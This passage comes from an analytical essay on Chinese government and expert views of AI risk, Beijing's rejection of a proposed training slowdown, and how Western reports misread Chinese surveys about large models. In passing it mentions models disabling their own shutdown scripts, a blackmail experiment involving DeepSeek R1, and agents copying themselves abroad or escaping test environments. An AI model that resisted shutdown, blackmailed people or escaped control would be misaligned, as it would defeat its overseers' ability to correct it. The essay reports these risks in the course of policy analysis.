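Gong Ke, who directs an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, objected to letting a few company heads decide how fast everyone should go. He thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, and he suggested regulating AI as countries regulate civil aviation, with strict safety rules and room for innovation. His objection is fair, but a new aircraft design can't carry paying passengers until a regulator certifies it, which can take years, even if the market is ready sooner. His aviation example therefore supports something closer to Amodei's compulsory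 wait than to a pace set by the market.

The panellists agreed that the industry already had to deal with recursive self-improvement. None of them was reported as suggesting that large models were too limited to be dangerous.

These are the views of senior advisers, not decisions of the state. Gao's word "paramount" was also a little stronger than the official line, since something paramount can override everything else. The day before the forum, the People's Daily had published an article describing safety and control as an increasingly important precondition for high-quality AI development, which means they have to be in place first.

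### Four explanations for refusing to slow down

Distrust of American motives has the most support in official statements. Xi said in July that countries should oppose stretching the idea of national security and putting their own security above that of others. Chen complained about export controls, and Wang Lihong accused unnamed countries of publishing false test reports to discredit foreign models. Guo's words about confrontation fit the same pattern. Faisal writes that the foreign ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their supremacy, but that charge came from the experts in the Global Times and does not appear in Guo's published remarks.

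This distrust explains why Beijing wouldn't accept Amodei's terms, but not why it offered no terms of its own for a slower pace, such as an equal limit on the largest training runs in both countries.

The wish to catch up is probably part of the explanation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after years of narrowing the American lead. Chen describes AI as a strategic industry and an area of competition between major powers. Officials don't say outright that China must refuse a slowdown because it is behind, but their emphasis on development suggests this view.

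A Chinese company that carries on gets closer to American companies if they slow down, and one that stops falls further behind if they don't. Carrying on is therefore better in both cases, unless the danger is large enough to outweigh the advantage or each side can check that the other has stopped. American officials can reason in the same way, and Johnson more or less did. Each government's decision to carry on then makes the other's look sensible, even if both would prefer a slower race.

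But a slowdown might hurt China less than this suggests. The state's plans are mostly about applications, and Chen also wants development to focus on practical uses. Factories and hospitals could spend years learning to use existing models even if nobody trained a larger one. The companies trying to match the best American models would lose the most. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the two countries' top models at only 2.7%. If that is a fair measure, freezing the gap would not leave China far behind.

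Foreign journalists and analysts often mention confidence in state control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint of an article by Lily Kuo of the New York Times, describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI: "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". Su also thinks China's central control of infrastructure could help it respond to a disaster.

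China could probably shut down a data centre or cut off a network faster than most countries. This would help if officials knew which machines to switch off, but much less if an agent had copied itself to computers abroad or if the model were open, since TC260 admits that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open model.

The official texts express less confidence in the state's control of AI than journalists attribute to Beijing. TC260 worries about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, Chen says law and governance often lag behind the technology, and Wang Zhiwei wants better tests. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks neither government is prepared for a real loss of control. Officials do have great faith in administration, since nearly all their remedies are new platforms, standards and reviews, but they can think the state should control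 AI without believing that it already can.

The explanation with the least support is doubt that general AI is near. Guo didn't offer it, and neither did Gao or Gong in their reported remarks. No official statement described here cites doubt about scaling as a reason to reject a slowdown.

The closest passage is in TC260's discussion of invented facts, where it says that theories and techniques for machine perception and understanding still need breakthroughs, and that decisions based on statistics can't be completely reliable. This is consistent with the views of Mei Hong and Zhang Yaqin. But an unreliable system can still be dangerous, sometimes because it is unreliable, and TC260 uses the point to argue for safeguards. On an earlier page, it also says that advances in planning, memory and reasoning keep extending what large models can do.

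Beijing's refusal suggests, if anything, that officials think better large models are worth having, whether or not they lead to general AI. If they thought larger models led nowhere, they would lose little by agreeing to stop enlarging them, and might save China a great deal of money and scarce chips. They could also trade that promise for something they wanted, such as looser export controls.

### Taking the danger seriously on China's own terms

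Some analysts think Beijing accepts much of what Amodei says about AI's dangers and objects mainly to who would set the rules. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher, told The Guardian there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. He pointed out that the new framework covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by leading models and recursive self-improvement, all among Amodei's main concerns.

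The timing supports him. Xi spoke about human control two months before Amodei's call, and Wang Lihong warned of extreme loss of control eleven days before it, so the concern was not just a polite response to American pressure. Leia Wang also says that Chinese regulators have shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes, which is the right direction for anyone worried about agents.

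But warnings are easy to issue, and the framework's measures demand much less of companies than what Amodei proposed in November. It relies on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and correct their mistakes. This suits a medical chatbot that gives poor advice, because the company can fix it, but it works much less well for a system that might escape its test environment, because the sandbox itself would have failed. TC260 wants to study rules for catastrophic risks, but that doesn't commit any company to delaying a model.

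The dangerous systems that Chen and Wang Lihong named were also all foreign. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, DeepSeek's R1 behaved much like American models, so the problem isn't limited to foreign systems. Wagner's view would be much stronger if a regulator had publicly delayed a leading Chinese model because of a risk to human control, or reported an incident at a Chinese laboratory in as much detail as TC260 gives to incidents elsewhere.

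Beijing has at least indicated where it would like to negotiate. TC260 wants countries to coordinate their rules through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A slowdown agreed there would answer the objection that American companies were setting the terms. But Washington would have to accept limits from a body its main rival created, and American officials would probably suspect China's motives for much the same reasons that Chinese officials suspect Amodei's.

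## How far the quoted views represent Chinese experts

English-language accounts of Chinese doubts about large models rely heavily on one January 2025 CSET report by Hannas and colleagues. The report shows that some very senior Chinese scientists had doubts, but not how many others shared them. A later article claims that most Chinese experts are sceptical, but the survey it cites doesn't report any views on large models.

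### How the CSET report chose its evidence

The report's evidence includes public statements that ten scientists made between October 2022 and July 2024. Hannas and colleagues don't explain how they chose the speakers or how many other statements they read. All ten held senior posts, such as head of an institute, laboratory or university, so their statements are weak evidence of what ordinary researchers think.

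The rest of the evidence comes from research papers, which the team selected in four steps:

1. They searched CSET's collection of scholarly literature for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that matched keywords for both large language models and general AI. This produced 35 papers.
2. They found 43 more through web searches, mostly on the sites of Chinese institutes.
3. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic.
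4. A subject expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that keep large models from becoming general AI.

The expert was looking for examples, so 24 out of 63 is not an estimate of how many researchers have doubts. The report doesn't describe the other 39 papers, some of which may be enthusiastic about large models. The keywords also miss people on both sides, such as teams that train bigger models without mentioning general AI and teams that build spiking networks without mentioning language models.

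Many of the highlighted papers don't reject large models either. Sorted roughly by subject, the 24 look like this:

| Main subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using, adapting or extending large models | 9 | Cheaper fine-tuning; personal assistants; video recognition |
| Testing large models or studying their faults | 8 | Logic puzzles; long texts; hallucination |
| Other approaches, tests or hardware | 7 | Spiking networks; the Tong Test; a chip that computes with light |

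People often study a technology's faults because they want to fix them. One of the 24 papers, by Cheng Bing, describes ChatGPT as opening an enormous new space for research in economics and the social sciences. Another, from 2021, proposes a way to control what a language model writes. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, whose companies Zhipu and Moonshot now make some of China's largest models, are among its authors.

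Several of the scientists Hannas and colleagues quote also wrote papers on the list. The team reasonably takes this as a sign of sincerity, but it means the papers are not independent evidence that the doubts are widespread. Song-Chun Zhu's name is on at least six of the 24. Beijing institutions account for 76% of the affiliations the team counted, though an earlier CSET study with a much larger collection of papers found a similar share, 70%.

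In one passage, Hannas and colleagues conclude that an "influential part" of China's AI community shares Western critics' concerns, and their evidence supports this. The summary on CSET's website goes further, describing "a chorus of ranking Chinese scientists" who consider it ill-advised to rely on large models alone. But even the summary doesn't call large models a dead end, and five of the ten expect them to play a part in general AI.

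The team could have estimated how common each view was by having two people independently sort all 63 papers into those that support large models as a route to general AI, those that reject them and those that take no position. This would still cover only published papers, and many engineers at AI companies publish little.

### The survey behind the "prevailing consensus"

In November 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published Fu's article on Chinese AI scepticism. Fu calls this scepticism "the prevailing consensus" and writes that most experts in the latest survey data view developing large language models negatively.

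The survey Fu cites is by Zeng Yi, the brain-inspired AI researcher, and his colleague Sun Kang at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng founded. They asked about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in every respect. Their paper, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), reports no questions about large language models.

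The team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging service WeChat, so respondents were self-selected. Of the 1,032 who gave valid answers, 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI development. Most of the rest worked in other natural sciences or outside research. The 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific societies or BAAI are the closest group to the senior scientists in the CSET report.

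| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses a risk to human existence | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with people | 69% | 69% |

Of the respondents with honours, 81% thought strong AI was achievable, as did more than 76% of the AI scholars and developers. Zeng and Sun conclude that people who work on AI were more optimistic about it than everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with Fu's summary. Fu may have been thinking of the large majority who saw a risk to human existence. But many of these respondents evidently both feared strong AI and wanted it developed, and neither opinion shows what they thought of language models.

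A few survey respondents with honours did doubt the technology, writing that basic questions about human intelligence remained unanswered or that computers worked too differently from living things. Only about 5% of the respondents with honours, or roughly three people, expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030.

The respondents were judging the AI of 2021, however. Fu notes that the survey came out before China's first AI chatbot, so some experts may have changed their minds since. This understates the problem, because Zeng and Sun collected the answers between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and published the results in March 2023, a few days before Baidu unveiled its chatbot.

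### Later surveys

The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence ran another survey in spring 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. This time the Center asked about large models. Its *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports answers from 566 people who filled in an anonymous online questionnaire by 4 April.

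About 27% supported the pause, and a further 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. Another 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it wouldn't work. Respondents agreed much more on other questions, with 86% expecting large models to have a positive effect on society and 91% wanting mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for models used in public services.

Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause and 81% supported mandatory rules. The exact percentages fit a group of 70 people, or a multiple of 70. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the team did not choose these people at random.

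Some respondents wrote that they didn't believe large models led to real intelligence and that the state shouldn't favour the models in its spending. This is direct evidence of the doubt that Fu describes, but the center doesn't report how many people said so. Most respondents probably didn't have strongly negative views of large models, since 86% expected the models to benefit society.

Zeng himself had signed the open letter, according to 沈 (2023), who interviewed him for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that May. The survey doesn't seem to have favoured his side much, since opinion on a pause was almost evenly divided. Of the respondents, 92% already knew about large models and 85% had used products based on them, though Henshall (2023) described it in TIME as a survey of "the Chinese public".

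The Jamestown Foundation had itself published a more recent survey than the one Fu cited, but it covered students, not experts. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Half of them expected AI to become more intelligent than people one day, and a third did not. Eighty percent thought AI would do more good than harm, while 17% saw it as a possible threat to humanity.

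Corvino and Li also misread the 2021 survey. They write that around 90% of its participants thought strong AI would appear only "after 2120". In fact, 89% is the total share who expected strong AI at some time. "After 2120" was the last of the dates offered, and the most popular was 2050. The mistake is understandable, because Zeng and Sun's wording is confusing. But like Fu's error, it makes Chinese experts look more sceptical than the data show.

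No one seems to have published a survey of a representative group of Chinese AI researchers on whether larger models will lead to general AI. The nearest equivalent is an international survey of 475 people by the AI researchers' association AAAI (2025), in which 53% of respondents were in North America and 20% in Asia. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI.

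Doubt about scaling was therefore also common among researchers outside China, at least in early 2025. This weakens the contrast Hannas and colleagues draw between Chinese scientists who recognise the limits of large models and an America committed to them. They mention American critics, but they largely compare Chinese professors with American companies. Two-thirds of AAAI's respondents worked mainly in universities, and Chinese companies are also building large models.

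A better survey could follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which collected forecasts in 2023 from 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences and journals, and checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents. A Chinese version would need to include company engineers and ask separately whether large models are sufficient for general AI, whether they are a component of it, and whether they are a dead end.

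### What speakers and interpreters have to gain

Zhu competes with large-model developers for research money, while Tang sells large models. Tang's company co-hosted AGI-Next, the January 2026 summit where he gave a keynote, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Statements against a speaker's interests are more informative. When Tang said in 2024 that scaling alone didn't guarantee general AI, he cast doubt on his own company's main product, though investors may also like to hear that a founder has ideas beyond scaling.

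Limited access to chips can bias people toward understating or overstating how much chips matter. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at the same summit named computing capacity and American export controls as key obstacles. Someone who can't buy enough chips has a reason to play down their importance, while an executive who wants the government to provide more computing power has a reason to emphasize it.

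Scientists in China also have to consider the Communist Party when they speak publicly. The newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experienced public figures usually avoid contradicting official positions and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. They can speak much more freely on questions the leadership hasn't settled. The route to general AI is one of these questions, so their disagreements about it are probably sincere. However, it is especially safe for them to say that China should explore several routes, because officials say so too.

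The post also argues that these statements are unlikely to be propaganda aimed at foreigners, because most come from Chinese-language talks that were given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Some speakers may still want to look like farsighted members of an international scientific elite.

Foreign analysts have interests too. Hannas, who led the CSET report, used to be the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. His co-author Maximilian Riesenhuber is a neuroscientist who studies how to apply knowledge of the brain to AI. They recommend more American funding for alternatives to large models and closer monitoring of Chinese research, which would benefit people in both their fields. CSET's 2023 study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, also ended by calling for a national monitoring programme. These interests could have affected which quotations they chose, but don't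 make the quotations inaccurate.

Other organisations select quotations for different reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected Chinese warnings in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Hannas and colleagues quote Zeng on the need to copy the brain, while MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He holds both views, so a reader of only one report would get an incomplete picture of him.

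Articles from the same publisher can give very different impressions. The Jamestown Foundation published Fu's article about a month after Johnson's, which argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's AI strategy. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that most influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. In 2026, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier.

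In interviews published in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, September 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi sees AI as a technology that can help many industries. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute said that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. These accounts can both be right, because Sheehan was describing the political leadership and Chorzempa was describing companies.

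### What the doubters build and where the money goes

*China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary published in Caixin in May 2026, said that leading academics and companies were "quietly abandoning the scaling laws of the past". But at least one Chinese company, Moonshot, still seems to be pursuing scale. By August it had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a Global Times article, celebrated it as the world's largest open-source model.

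The institutions that the best-known doubters lead or work for mostly build what those doubters recommend:

| Scientist | What general AI needs, in the scientist's view | What the institution or research team has built |
|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu | A different architecture with its own values | TongTong and the Tong Test |
| Zeng Yi | A brain-like structure | Spiking networks |
| Xu Bo | Large models with brain-like features | SpikingBrain, converted from an Alibaba model |
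| Huang Tiejun | Large models, bodies and brain-inspired designs | Wudao, one of China's first large language models |
| Tang Jie | Scale plus memory and learning from experience | The GLM models |

The last three are consistent with the component claim, because people who believe it have good reason to build large models. Only Zhu and Zeng have worked mostly on something else. Zhang Yaqin, who complained that language models don't truly understand the physical world, also co-wrote a survey of personal assistants built on such models.

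Private investors strongly favour large models. In Beijing's Haidian district, more than 90 companies were developing them by 2024, not counting universities and state institutes. Zhipu was worth $2.5 billion in May 2024 and about 50 times as much by June 2026. That September it raised 33.5 billion yuan, more than 100 times the most that Haidian's technology zone had proposed to spend in a year on its fund for brain-inspired AI and new model architectures. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because it sets a company's fundraising against a district's draft budget.

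But a company can make money from large models without expecting them to become general AI. It can also use methods that others have paid to develop. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports American companies' accusations that Chinese laboratories trained models on the output of American ones (distillation). It considers this only part of the explanation for the Chinese models' success, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

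Spending that brings no quick income is better evidence of belief. Tang plans to put most of Zhipu's new money into recursive self-improvement, which suggests he believes the company's present models can lead much further. Zeng's doubts also seem sincere, because he has kept working on spiking networks while fame and money went to large models.

### Reading statements from before DeepSeek's rise

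The CSET report came out in January 2025, the same month DeepSeek released R1. Every statement in it by the ten scientists predates both R1 and o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. The statements are best read as judgements on GPT-4's generation of models, not on the systems of late 2026.

R1 also removed one practical reason to doubt large models. Before then, a Chinese scientist might reasonably have thought that a country short of advanced chips couldn't keep up by building them. DeepSeek came close to the best American models at much lower cost. In their later report on Wuhan, Hannas and colleagues took this as a sign that scaled-up models might not be the only or even the most viable way forward. But R1 is itself a large language model, with 671 billion parameters, so its success is evidence for reinforcement learning and more efficient use of computing power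 rather than for abandoning large models.

The scientists' views have since diverged. Zhu repeated his criticism in July 2026, when large models were far more capable and more popular, so his doubts don't depend on the weaknesses of GPT-4. Tang became more confident that large models could overcome their limits. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reaffirmed his commitment to AGI at a closed investor meeting in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson describes. He wasn't addressing the public or foreign governments, but he may have been trying to raise money.
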